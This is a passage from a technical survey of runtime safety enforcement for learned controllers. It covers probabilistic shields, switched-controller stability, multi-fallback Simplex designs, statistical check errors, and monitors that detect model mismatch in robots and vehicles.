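The threshold applies to each decision separately, and the calculation assumes that the controller will behave as safely as possible afterwards. The total risk of a journey can therefore exceed the threshold even if every decision meets it. Suppose a delivery robot passes many corners, and at each one it can take a shortcut with a 1% chance of a crash or a detour with none. With a threshold of 5%, the shield permits every shortcut, because each one carries a 1% risk if the robot takes only detours from then on. A robot that takes ten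 shortcuts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% chance of crashing, and one that takes a hundred has a 63% chance.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that in general no shield can both limit the total risk and leave every sufficiently safe controller alone. In their counterexample, a robot enters the left or right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor offers a safe action and a reckless one that always causes a crash, and the permitted crash probability is 50%.

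A controller that is reckless in only one corridor, left or right, crashes half the time, which is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with acceptable controllers must therefore permit the reckless action in both corridors. But then it also permits a controller that is reckless in both, which always crashes. The shield can't distinguish these controllers because it observes only what a controller does in the corridor it entered. Heck and colleagues prove the same result for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of zero, the classical shield enforces the limit without interfering with acceptable controllers.

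Heck and colleagues then describe two kinds of shield that are still possible. A pessimistic shield is computed as if the controller would have behaved as dangerously as possible wherever the run didn't go. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield is computed from the safest possible behaviour in those places instead. It never interferes with an acceptable controller, but it can't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

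Their most useful shields begin with only the safest actions and add others from experience. After each run, a program checks the choices that the controller proposed. It permits a choice in future runs if the total risk would stay within the limit even for the worst controller that the enlarged shield allows. In the corridor example, once the program permits recklessness on the left, it can never permit recklessness on the right. The program has to wait until the run is over because, if it updated the shield immediately, it would permit recklessness in whichever corridor the robot entered, and a reckless robot would always crash.

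The table gives results for controllers trained without regard to safety, with a limit of 20% on the total probability of failure. Each entry for a shield shows the failure probability, followed by the share of actions that the shield allowed. The per-step shield blocks actions that increase the risk by more than a fixed amount.

| Task | No shield | Classical | Per-step | Built from experience |
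|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% |
| Drone, smaller model | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% |
| Drone, larger model | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |

The per-step shield exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks, where it blocked no actions. On the larger drone model, it allowed more actions than the shield built from experience and stayed within the limit, but nothing guaranteed in advance that it would. The classical shield was always safe but often very restrictive. In the corridor, it allowed only 2% of the actions of a controller that already met the limit.

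le Court et al. (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a strict bound on total risk during training and afterwards by a different method. They add information to the state and restrict the agent's actions accordingly. Their guarantee requires engineers to know the probabilities that matter for safety.

### The 2026 toolkit and its grid worlds

Building a shield used to require expertise in formal methods and a lot of custom code. Pranger and Könighofer address this with TempestPy, a library that computes probabilistic shields and connects them to standard reinforcement-learning software. They also provide a set of grid worlds, each with an automatically generated model.

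In one of these worlds, an agent has to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. The shielded agents' few falls are consistent with the theory, since a threshold above zero permits some risk at every step.

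In another world, an adversary patrols the grid and tries to catch the agent. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary would always make the move that was worst for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably.

These experiments show that the software works and that a shield can make learning easier. They provide little evidence about whether shields are safe on real machines, because the library generates each model and its world from the same description. The model is therefore correct by construction, whereas a correct model is the hardest thing to achieve for a physical plant.

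### What replaces the proof about controllers

A shield's guarantee has three preconditions.

The model must include every outcome that can occur and that affects safety. It may leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, and it may include outcomes that never occur. If the real robot sometimes slides an extra cell and the model excludes this, the shield will permit holding speed at distance 4, after which even full braking may not prevent a crash. Alshiekh and colleagues build this precondition into the game. The controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. Some researchers learn the model from data, in which case the data must show that the model covers the outcomes that affect safety.

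The system must start inside the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes ensuring safety from any other state as hopeless. For example, a robot switched on two cells from the wall at speed 3 will crash whatever actions the shield permits. Engineers have to check only the possible starting states, which is usually easy.

**A correct synthesis tool.** A bug in the program that solves the game can put an unsafe action on the permitted list. Before Pranger and Könighofer's work, the tool underneath TempestPy had no sound algorithms for probabilistic games with an adversary, so its results for such games lacked a formal guarantee. For an ordinary safety game, engineers can check the result with a second, much simpler program, which confirms that the winning region contains no forbidden state, that each state in it has a permitted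 action, and that no permitted action can lead out of it.

A shield can be hard to review because it may be a table with millions of entries. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates small decision trees that show which actions the shield allows in a given situation and why it rejects the others. In the experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. They could help an engineer notice that a shield permits an action it shouldn't.

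### How many states a program can handle

The amount of computation is proportional to the number of states, which grows very quickly as robots or variables are added. One robot in front of a wall has 44 states. Five such robots sharing a floor have 44⁵ combinations, or about 165 million. Physical quantities are also continuous, so engineers must divide them into intervals to build a finite game. With 100 intervals per variable, a car with four state variables has 100 million states. The quadrotor that the closed-loop verification tools could not handle has twelve variables and would have 10²⁴ states.

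Cano and colleagues measured the growth for a vehicle on a flat grid with limits on its speed, acceleration and higher derivatives. Their states contain only positions, so the shield has to compute the other quantities from recent positions. Enforcing a limit on the kth derivative requires the last k positions, and they prove that fewer are not always enough. In the worst case, the computing time grows with the number of positions on the grid raised to the power k + 1.

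Cano and colleagues reduce the work by solving the problem in stages. The program first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and so on. At each stage it ignores histories that failed an earlier one. With limits on four derivatives and a grid of about 57,000 positions, the staged method took 19.1 seconds on a laptop and the direct method 48.1. On a slightly longer grid, the staged method took 24.3 seconds and the direct method exceeded the one-minute timeout. When they used the longer grid with a faster vehicle and looser limits, both methods timed out because the early stages no longer removed anything.

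Leaving out irrelevant detail often helps more than a faster algorithm. The *Seaquest* agent learned from colour images of the screen, but its shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. For the car driving around the block, the shield had to track only which sides of the car were close to a wall. The simulator supplied this information in both cases, but a real vehicle would have to get it from sensors, possibly through another neural network.

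Könighofer and colleagues point out that for systems with continuous states, no algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer in every case. Researchers therefore accept shields that forbid more than necessary, or study only simpler plants. A continuous shield might also reach a state where it has no safe action available, and *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to rule this out in advance.

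### Computing the shield online

When the full table is too large, a program can compute the relevant part while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues describe an online method in which the program uses the time between two decisions to model the next few steps. It then analyses the actions available at the decisions the agent could face next. This also works in environments that engineers don't know completely beforehand, such as a warehouse whose layout changes.

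Unlike a shield computed in advance, the method guarantees neither permanent safety nor an upper limit on computing time. It checks only a few steps ahead, so guaranteeing permanent safety would require something like the terminal condition in Black-Box Simplex. Because an answer may take arbitrarily long, Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait for one, as a warehouse robot can by stopping in an aisle.

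Looking up an action in a finished shield is much more predictable. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, even the slowest shields, which update themselves between runs, handled about 700 queries per second on average, or one every 1.4 milliseconds. Their largest model had 87,000 states, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. These speeds would suit many robots, if engineers can describe everything relevant to safety in a model of that size.

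## Whether separate proofs survive selection and switching

A decision module that chooses among several verified controllers needs a proof about how it chooses, in addition to the proofs for the individual controllers. Each controller's proof covers what happens if that controller stays in charge, and switching creates trajectories that none of these proofs cover. Having more options than a module with a single fallback therefore doesn't guarantee that the module is at least as safe.

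### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

The standard source on this problem is Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* follows one of its examples to build another unstable system from stable parts. Lecture slides from TU Delft give a version that a reader can check by hand. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. Under controller 1, they change at the rates

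−x₁ + 10x₂ and −100x₁ − x₂,

and under controller 2, at the rates

−x₁ + 100x₂ and −10x₁ − x₂.

Under either controller alone, the state spirals clockwise into the origin. Each turn takes about 0.2 seconds and brings the state 18% closer. If the module instead uses controller 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and controller 2 whenever they have the same sign, the state's distance from the origin grows about 82-fold with every turn.

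To see why, leave out the −x₁ and −x₂ terms at first. They shrink the state by a factor of e⁻ᵗ in t seconds under either controller and don't change its direction. Without them, each controller moves the state around a fixed ellipse:

- Under controller 1, 10x₁² + x₂² stays constant, so the ellipse is √10 ≈ 3.16 times as tall as it is wide.
- Under controller 2, x₁² + 10x₂² stays constant, so the ellipse is 3.16 times as wide as it is tall.

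Start on the horizontal axis at a distance of 1 from the origin. Controller 1 moves the state a quarter of the way around its tall ellipse, to the vertical axis at a distance of 3.16. The module then switches to controller 2, which moves the state around a wide ellipse to the horizontal axis at a distance of 10. The other half of the turn multiplies the distance by 10 again, which makes 100 for the whole turn. Each quarter takes π/(2√1000) ≈ 0.0497 seconds, so the terms left out shrink the state by e^(−0.199) over the turn, and the total growth is

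100 × e^(−0.199) ≈ 82.

Either controller would bring the state back in during the next quarter turn, but the module always switches just before then. If the module uses the two controllers in the opposite quadrants, the distance shrinks about 122-fold per turn, far faster than under either controller alone.

Any fixed blend of the two motions is also stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) discusses two-dimensional systems of this kind, in which every constant setting is stable but some repeating pattern of switches is unstable. As its title says, checking every repeating pattern would still not be enough. Engineers therefore need a proof that covers every switching sequence the module might produce.

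### Three remedies and their conditions

**A common Lyapunov function.** If a single function V decreases under every controller, it decreases however the module switches. Take the weight on a spring from the first section, with its certificate V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², and add a second controller that doubles the damping. Under this controller, V changes at the rate

−0.2x₁² − 0.2x₁x₂ − 4.2x₂²,

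which is also negative everywhere except at the origin. The module can switch between the two dampings as often as it likes, and the weight will still settle.

Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain how to look for such a function when the plant is linear under each controller. If the matrix Aᵢ describes the motion under controller i, a solver searches for one matrix P that makes AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ negative definite for every i. Such a P always exists if all the controllers are stable and their matrices commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair). No such P exists for the two controllers in the example above, because it would rule out the instability shown there.

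The search can also fail when the system is stable. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of controllers that have no common quadratic function, and they use a function made of several quadratic pieces to prove that the pair is stable under arbitrary switching. If a linear system is stable under arbitrary switching, a common function always exists, but it may have a complicated shape.

**Separate functions with a minimum dwell time.** Each controller can have its own Lyapunov function if it stays in charge long enough after every switch. In the unstable example, let V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². With the shrinking terms included, each function falls at exactly twice its own value per second while its controller is active. At a switch, the function that now matters can be up to ten times as large as the previous one. If each controller stays in charge for at least τ seconds, one such stay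 followed by a switch multiplies the relevant function by at most

10 × e^(−2τ).

This is below 1 if τ is greater than ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 seconds. The unstable rule switches every 0.05 seconds, about 23 times as often as this guarantee allows.

Lin and Antsaklis report that a sufficient dwell time exists for any finite set of exponentially stable linear systems. The module may occasionally switch sooner if the average time between switches is long enough. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives a condition that doesn't involve time. Whenever a controller takes over, its own function must be no larger than when that controller last gave up control. The unstable example fails this test. If the state starts at a distance of 1, V₁ is 9.05 when controller 1 hands over and 820 when it takes over again a quarter turn later.

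Engineers can impose a minimum dwell time only on switches that can safely be delayed, such as handing control back to the learned controller. An enforcer can't wait to overrule a learned controller that is driving towards a wall. The standard dwell-time result also assumes that every controller is stable, which engineers usually haven't proved for the learned one.

If the requirement is safety and not stability, switching is safe when all the controllers share an invariant set that contains no unsafe states. Each controller keeps the plant inside that set, so any sequence of switches does too, by the same induction as in the classical proof.

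The controllers must all keep the state in the same set. Overlapping sets are not enough. In the example, controller 1 keeps the state in the ellipse V₁ ≤ 10 and controller 2 keeps it in the ellipse V₂ ≤ 10. Suppose every state within distance 3.2 of the origin is safe, which includes both ellipses. A state on the horizontal axis at distance 1 is in both ellipses, but half a turn of the bad switching takes it to distance 9.05.

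Engineers can still use separate safe sets if the module checks the state at every switch and activates a controller only when the state is inside that controller's set. The state is then always in the active controller's safe set, however fast the module switches. Here the check would block the first switch to controller 2, because V₂ would be about 91 and the limit is 10.

This entry check does not restore stability. From a distance of 0.01, the bad rule would still drive the state out to about 2.5 in a quarter of a second before the check blocked a switch. The plant would stay safe, but it might never settle.

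### An agent that learns only to switch

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a common Lyapunov function to make learning safe more than a decade before shields for reinforcement learning. Engineers design several controllers to descend on the same function L, and the agent learns by trial and error which one to use at each moment, rather than sending commands to the plant directly. Any choice of controller preserves the guarantee, so the system needs no decision module to reject bad choices.

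The main theorem assumes that L is positive outside a target set T, and that every action the agent can take outside T either moves the plant into T or lowers L by at least Δ. The plant then reaches T from state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise L would fall to zero or below outside T, where it must be positive. With L(s) = 10 and Δ = 0.5, for example, the plant arrives within 20 steps. On the way, L never rises above its starting value, so the states where L is at or below that value form the shared safe set.

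The theorem holds for any learning algorithm. Even if the agent explores at random or follows a badly trained policy, the worst it can do is take longer or use more energy than necessary. In simulations of four control problems, including swinging up and balancing a pendulum, agents designed this way performed reasonably from the beginning and learned faster.

Perkins and Barto also prove a weaker theorem for plants with random disturbances, where no controller can guarantee that L falls in every step. If L is bounded and always has some minimum chance of falling by Δ, the plant eventually reaches T with probability 1. But L can rise on the way, so the theorem doesn't limit how long the plant takes or guarantee that it stays in the set where it started.

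The hard part of the method is finding L. The method suits tasks such as bringing a plant to a target, keeping it there or following a path. As Perkins and Barto acknowledge, requiring every controller to descend on L may also exclude the best way to do the task. For instance, a driver who has to reverse out of a dead end first moves away from the destination, so distance to the destination would be a poor choice of L.

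### Several verified fallbacks in one Simplex system

Jäger and colleagues use separate regions with an entry check in their multi-candidate Simplex design. Their robot must stay within 1 m of a path. They tried 24 settings of a path-following controller and kept two as fallbacks. One, tuned for 1 m/s, can recover from more states, while the other, tuned for 1.5 m/s, usually recovers faster. Verifying one setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

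Besides the core and the certified regions described earlier, which here depend on the path's curvature, the verification gives the longest time that each fallback could need to bring the robot back to the core. Jäger and colleagues call this figure the dwell time, though it measures how long a recovery takes and doesn't prohibit earlier switches. The module then follows four rules:

1. It passes the learned controller's command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next state, and it remembers which one.
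2. If no fallback qualifies, the remembered one takes over. It can recover from the current state because the module checked this in the previous period.
3. During a recovery, the module may change to a fallback with a shorter maximum recovery time if the predicted state lies in that fallback's region. It never changes to a slower one, so each recovery contains only a few switches.
4. When the robot is well inside the core, the learned controller gets control back.

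Adding a second fallback gives the learned controller more room, because a command only has to pass the check for one of the two. In simulations that used the same equations as the proofs, the learned controller's stand-in could drift up to 0.71 m from the path before the module intervened, compared with 0.60 m and 0.66 m when each fallback was used alone. None of the 4,000 runs broke the 1 m limit, even though every run included a fault that reversed the steering for three seconds.

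The guarantee has a gap where the path's curvature changes. At runtime, the module finds the curvature ranges that the robot could meet during a recovery and accepts only states in the certified regions for all of them. Jäger and colleagues conclude that the recovery is safe even if the curvature moves from one range to another on the way, but this doesn't follow in general. A change of curvature alters the robot's motion just as a change of controller does, and, as in the example of the two ellipses, a state can start in both regions and still end up outside both. Engineers could close the gap by computing regions that allow the curvature to vary across all the relevant ranges during a recovery, but these regions would probably be smaller. In simulation, the path's curvature changed every few metres without causing a violation, so the gap may matter little for this robot, but the largest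 deviation was 0.98 m.

Jäger and colleagues also argue that the system is stable under any switching once the robot is in the core, because a common Lyapunov function exists there. That function decreases under the fallback, but nobody has shown that it decreases under the learned controller, so the argument supports safety after the learned controller regains control, but not stability. Their printed algorithm also sends the learned controller's first command after the switch back without testing it, and so relies on the core being far from the edge of the certified region.

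On the real robot, predicting one control period ahead was inadequate because of wheel slip and other effects missing from the model. The team therefore had the module predict further ahead so that it would intervene earlier. The table combines their results on three circular tracks with injected faults. Each entry gives the largest deviation, followed by the number of interventions in which the robot broke the 1 m limit.

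| Prediction | 1 m/s fallback only | 1.5 m/s fallback only | Switching between both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m; 10 of 16 | 9.46 m; 9 of 20 | 10.82 m; 8 of 12 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m; 13 of 24 | 2.31 m; 14 of 18 | 1.96 m; 9 of 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m; 0 of 41 | 0.94 m; 0 of 45 | 1.11 m; 3 of 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m; 0 of 25 | 0.68 m; 0 of 21 | 0.58 m; 0 of 24 |

When the module predicted half a second ahead, each fallback kept the robot within the limit on its own, but the combination violated it three times. Jäger and colleagues found that these violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. One plausible reason is that the module allows this switch anywhere in the faster fallback's certified region, including near the edge, where a small error in the model is enough to make recovery fail. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead was the only setting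 that was safe in every configuration, but that figure came from experiments and is not part of the proof.

The slowest of 81,749 decisions on the robot took 4.13 ms, about 150 times the average. Jäger and colleagues recommend investigating the difference with a formal timing analysis.

### A library of fallbacks that nobody has proved

Preparing certified regions in advance is impractical if the robot discovers its surroundings as it moves. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, therefore give the enforcer a library of fallback manoeuvres, such as stopping, reversing or turning into a side room, without requiring a proof for any of them. In every control period, the enforcer does the following:

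1. It simulates each manoeuvre for a few seconds from the current state and records the smallest safety margin along the way.
2. For each manoeuvre whose margin stays positive, it works out which commands would keep that margin from shrinking too fast. These commands form the manoeuvre's permitted set.
3. It selects the manoeuvre with the largest permitted set and sends the command in that set closest to the learned controller's.
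4. If no manoeuvre qualifies, it carries out the one with the best margin, with no guarantee that this is safe.

The team simulated a hospital robot in narrow corridors. Stretchers fill the corridor's width and travel at 3 m/s, slightly faster than the robot's top speed of 2.85 m/s, so the robot has to wait in a side room until they pass. The robot succeeded in 86 of 100 trials, with an average computing time of 8 ms. Enforcers with a single fallback that retraced the robot's route succeeded in at most 14. This comparison is somewhat one-sided, because retracing the route can't get the robot out of the way.

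A more informative comparison used the same library with a different selection rule, which chose the manoeuvre that allowed the smallest change to the desired command. This rule succeeded in only 1 of 100 trials. Choosing the smallest immediate change can leave the robot with few options later, even though every manoeuvre considered has passed the same check.

The method's main limitation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that a manoeuvre can be safe for the simulated period and still leave the enforcer without an acceptable manoeuvre at the next step. Suppose a stretcher is 2 m behind the robot in a corridor with no side rooms, and the gap closes at 0.15 m/s even when the robot flees at full speed. Fleeing passes the check at first because the gap shrinks by only 1.08 m in the 7.2 seconds that the enforcer simulates. About six seconds later the gap is below 1.08 m, so fleeing fails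 the check and the enforcer has no acceptable manoeuvre left.

A larger library helps only with the current decision. Kim and colleagues prove that if some safe manoeuvre exists with enough clearance, and the library contains a similar one, the enforcer will find a manoeuvre that is safe for the simulated period. If clearance is measured as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the safe manoeuvre has half a metre of it, a manoeuvre whose path always stays less than half a metre from the safe one is similar enough. The proof doesn't rule out a dead end beyond the simulated period.

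The guarantee becomes permanent under stronger conditions. Every manoeuvre must end in a set where the plant can stay safe, which is the terminal condition used in plan checking. Each manoeuvre's margin must be a valid barrier function, and the plant and the constraints must stay fixed. Under these conditions, if the chosen manoeuvre has a positive margin now, the enforcer's command keeps that margin positive. At least that manoeuvre therefore still qualifies in the next period, so the enforcer can switch to another but never has to.

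### When the check is a statistical test

Every check so far has been a calculation that is right if the model and the state are right. Some modules instead use a test that can be wrong by chance, such as a learned critic that scores commands or a limited number of random simulations. Selection then creates a different problem. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft preprint marked as version 0.5, analyses this problem.

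Suppose a test wrongly passes any given bad command with probability α = 0.05. The learned controller submits one candidate after another, and the module executes the first to pass, as happens when a planner tries again after each rejection. If all k candidates are bad and the test errors are independent, a bad command passes with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

If the test has an error rate of 5% for each candidate and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is 0.40 for 10 candidates and 0.92 for 50. The plant then receives a candidate that passed because of an error.

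The worst case is when no two errors ever happen together, not when they are independent. Their probabilities then add up to kα, up to a maximum of 1, so ten candidates give 0.5 and 20 make a bad command certain. If the errors always happen together, for instance because every test relies on the same misread sensor, the probability stays at 0.05. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related have to assume the worst case, kα.

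The Bonferroni correction is a simple fix that tests each of the k candidates at the level α/k. The worst-case total is then k × α/k = α, however the errors are related. For a total of 0.05, the module must test each of 10 candidates at 0.005, or each of 50 at 0.001. This makes the test stricter, so the module will also reject more good commands.

It is easy to set k too low, because when a learned controller shares sensors with the module, k has to count every candidate the controller could have chosen, not just those it submitted. In Wan and colleagues' example, the danger of each candidate depends on a different noisy measurement. A learned controller that reads the same 50 measurements could submit only the candidate that looks safest. A bad command would still pass on that single attempt with probability 0.92, because the measurement that looks most harmless is the one most likely to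 contain an error. This requires no hostile intent, since designers would want the controller to choose the option that looks safest. For a steering angle that can take any value in a range, the number of possible candidates is infinite, and dividing by k no longer works.

### Certifying everything the module would admit

Wan and colleagues' first theorem identifies what engineers should measure instead. A command is viable if it keeps the plant safe and leaves the fallback able to recover. The admitted set is every command the module would pass at a given moment, whether or not the learned controller proposes it. The worst-case probability, over all possible learned controllers, that the plant receives a nonviable proposal equals the probability that the admitted set contains at least one nonviable command.

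The proof is short:

- If a bad proposal reaches the plant, the module must have admitted it, so the admitted set contained a bad command. This assumes that the learned controller can't bypass the module.
- If the admitted set contains a bad command, a controller that knew the true state could find that command and propose it.

The argument is sound, given technical conditions that hold automatically when the number of commands is finite. Its second half depends on a controller with more information than any real one could have. A real controller might therefore be safe behind a module that sometimes admits bad commands, but engineers would need evidence about that particular controller. Wan and colleagues say that certifying the whole set is necessary for a guarantee that covers every controller, but not for safety itself, since a command that isn't viable may turn out to be harmless.

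A module can certify a whole set of commands at once, as with the car braking for an obstacle. Suppose the sensor data imply that the obstacle is at least 29 m away, and that such statements are wrong at most 5% of the time. The module admits every command after which the car can still stop within 29 m. All the admitted commands rely on the same statement about distance, and none of them is bad if it is true, so the learned controller can try one command or 50 without raising the risk above 5%.

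This also explains why selection causes no such problem in classical Simplex. Wan and colleagues recover that design as a special case in which the module knows the state and applies an exact rule, so the only remaining risk comes from the proof about the fallback. Similarly, the filter that draws hundreds of random plans, described in the section on plan checking, doesn't become less safe as it draws more if its check on each plan is exact.

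The learned controller must not be able to add commands to the certified set. A module can safely limit itself to the commands the controller suggests, because that can only shrink the set. But if the module skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a badly calibrated controller can get any command executed.

Errors also accumulate over time. A module that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, so an error rate of 5% per decision guarantees nothing about the hour. To keep the total at 5% by division, with 10 candidates per decision, each test would need an error rate of about 1 in 7 million. Wan and colleagues recommend bounding the state for the whole run at once. If the true state stays within the estimated bounds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ, and the module's check is exact, the probability of a violation is at most

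Γ + η,

where η is the remaining risk in the proof made before deployment. The bound holds even if engineers replace the learned controller in the middle of the run. Γ depends entirely on how well the system can estimate its state, and Wan and colleagues also prove that no module can be both reliable and useful when two states look alike but require different decisions.

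## What happens when the model or the state estimate is wrong

An enforcer applies a proof about a model of the system to a state estimated from sensor data. Recoverable regions, proofs about networks, plan checks and shields all need both the model and the estimate to be right, so a wrong model can invalidate a check made at runtime as easily as a proof completed in advance.

### Which view copes best with a wrong model

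Checking at runtime instead of in advance doesn't help if the check uses the same wrong model. In the plan-checking example, the car starts its stored braking plan at 20 m/s, 25.5 m from the obstacle. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 9.7 m/s. With a region computed in advance, the car hit the obstacle at 10.1 m/s under the same fault.

The designs differ in how quickly an error grows. A controller that reacts to the measured state corrects some of the error. Take the plant xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ from the two-neuron example, and suppose that a steady wind, missing from the model, adds 0.1 in every step. Under the controller u = −x/2, the state settles at 0.2, well inside the proved set between −1 and 1. Under a stored plan of zero commands, the wind's effect accumulates uncorrected, and a state that starts at zero reaches the edge of the set in ten steps.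 Black-Box Simplex normally replaces its stored plan every period, which limits the drift, but it follows an old plan whenever it rejects the new ones, which tends to happen near unsafe states.

A cautious enforcer also gives some unintended protection against model errors. If its recoverable region is small, it interferes more than it needs to when the model is accurate, but the unused space leaves room for error. The plan check that let the simulated F-16s come within half a foot of their limit left almost no such room.

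Plan checks are easier to correct than shields or classical designs. If a car detects that its brakes are weak, the plan checker can use the new braking figure in the next period. A shield would require solving its game again, and a classical design would usually need a new proof.

There is little evidence for ranking the views, because most of the experiments ran in simulators built on the same equations as the proofs. Jäger and colleagues used a physical robot, but it is unknown whether a plan check or a shield would have handled its wheel slip better. The kind of error probably matters more than the choice of view. Engineers can design for an error whose size they can bound, but an effect that nobody thought of will show up only in the plant's behaviour.

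### Checking the model while the plant runs

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer that lets a program check at runtime whether the real plant behaves as the verified model allows.

The advance proof treats the controller's choices and the plant's motion as one program. It shows that every state the program can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. At runtime, a monitor takes two measured states, one before and one after a step, and checks whether some run of the program leads from the first to the second. If one does, the proof's safety guarantee covers the second state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. ModelPlex does most of the logical reasoning beforehand and produces a formula, so the monitor only has to insert the measurements.

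A Simplex decision module checks commands. ModelPlex monitors check both commands and whether the plant moved as the model allows, and they come with a proof that the monitors are correct.

In the car's model, full braking reduces the speed by at least 0.8 m/s in each 0.1-second period. Suppose the car starts braking fully at 20.2 m/s, 25.5 m from an obstacle, and one period later its speed is 19.6 m/s. The model doesn't allow a drop of only 0.6 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm immediately. By then the car is 23.5 m from the obstacle and needs 32 m to stop. If the car had braked hard for a single period 100 m earlier, the same alarm would have come early enough for the car to stop. A monitor helps only if it can detect the error before the plant depends on the part of the model that is wrong, and engineers can sometimes arrange this with a short test.

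*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that such monitors detect a violation as early as possible. According to the model, the fallback could recover if it intervened at the start of the violation. But the monitor can detect a violation only through its physical effects, after the plant has moved in a way the model excludes.

The paper also extends the method to plants whose sensors give only partial information about the state. Sensor noise delays fault detection. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the measured loss of speed over one period can be wrong by 0.2 m/s. With the weak brakes, the measured loss can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 m/s, and some of those values fit the model. Over three periods, the model requires a loss of 2.4 m/s, which would be measured as at least 2.2 m/s, but the measured loss with the weak brakes is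 at most 2.0 m/s. A monitor that compares speeds three periods apart will therefore always detect the fault.

### Changing the rule when the model stops fitting

The system still has to act after the alarm. Könighofer and colleagues describe one approach, Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control. While the environment behaves as the proof assumed, the learned controller may choose only actions that a verified strategy permits. Once the environment is seen to behave differently, the controller may also choose other actions, including unsafe ones.

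A list of permitted actions is justified only if the model behind it is correct. On ice, for example, a rule that permits only full braking could forbid steering round the obstacle, which may be the only manoeuvre that would work. The method can also reward the controller for getting closer to states that the model describes correctly, which guides it back to where the proof applies. Könighofer and colleagues note that this makes unsafe behaviour less likely even if engineers have verified the strategy for only part of the environment.

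According to *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), none of the earlier formal methods guarantees safety once the modelling assumptions fail. The paper proposes an algorithm, model update learning, for cases where engineers don't have a single correct model at design time. Even then, a proof has to start from some true description of the environment.

### Guarding against every model that fits the data

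Engineers who don't know the exact model may still be able to specify a set of possible models. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield that works for every model in the set. They estimate each transition probability from samples and keep an interval around the estimate that contains the true value with high confidence. They then design the shield for the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

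The intervals can be wide when an action has been tried only a few times. If an action caused no crashes in 10 trials, a 95% interval of the kind they use allows a crash probability of up to 31%. After 100 trials without a crash the upper limit is 3.6%, and after 1,000 it is 0.4%.

Their shield also limits the total risk of a run, which a threshold on each decision doesn't do. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. With every action, it declares a budget for each possible next state. This budget must be 1 if the state is a violation, and otherwise at least an upper bound on the risk that remains from that state under the safest behaviour. The shield accepts the choice if the expected budget after the step, under the worst-case transition probabilities, is no larger than the current one.

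Take the delivery robot whose shortcuts each carry a 1% risk of a crash, and give it a budget of 5%. After the first shortcut, its remaining budget y has to satisfy

0.01 × 1 + 0.99y ≤ 0.05,

so y is at most 4.04%. The budget is enough for five shortcuts, and after that the robot has to take detours (apart from a roughly 10% chance of a sixth shortcut, because the agent may randomise). If the data show only that the risk lies between 0.5% and 2%, the shield assumes 2% and permits two shortcuts.

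The budget doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof for shields that limit total risk, because the agent now supplies information that their shields lacked. In their two-corridor example, the agent has to assign its budget to the left or right corridor before it knows which it will enter, so it can't take large risks in both.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main properties, first for the set of models and then for the real environment:

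- **Soundness.** Every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit for every model in the set, and the agent never runs out of permitted choices. The proof needs a finite description of the states that matter for safety, and an upper bound on risk that is within the limit at the start.
- **Near-optimality.** For every safe policy there is a permitted one that earns almost as much reward. Here the starting risk has to be strictly below the limit, and the safety-relevant part of the history has to determine the full history. The gap disappears if the bound on risk is exact.

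Both carry over to the real environment if its probabilities lie inside the intervals, though the reward gap then also depends on the intervals' width. In the experiments, the team chose intervals that would contain the real probabilities with 95% confidence.

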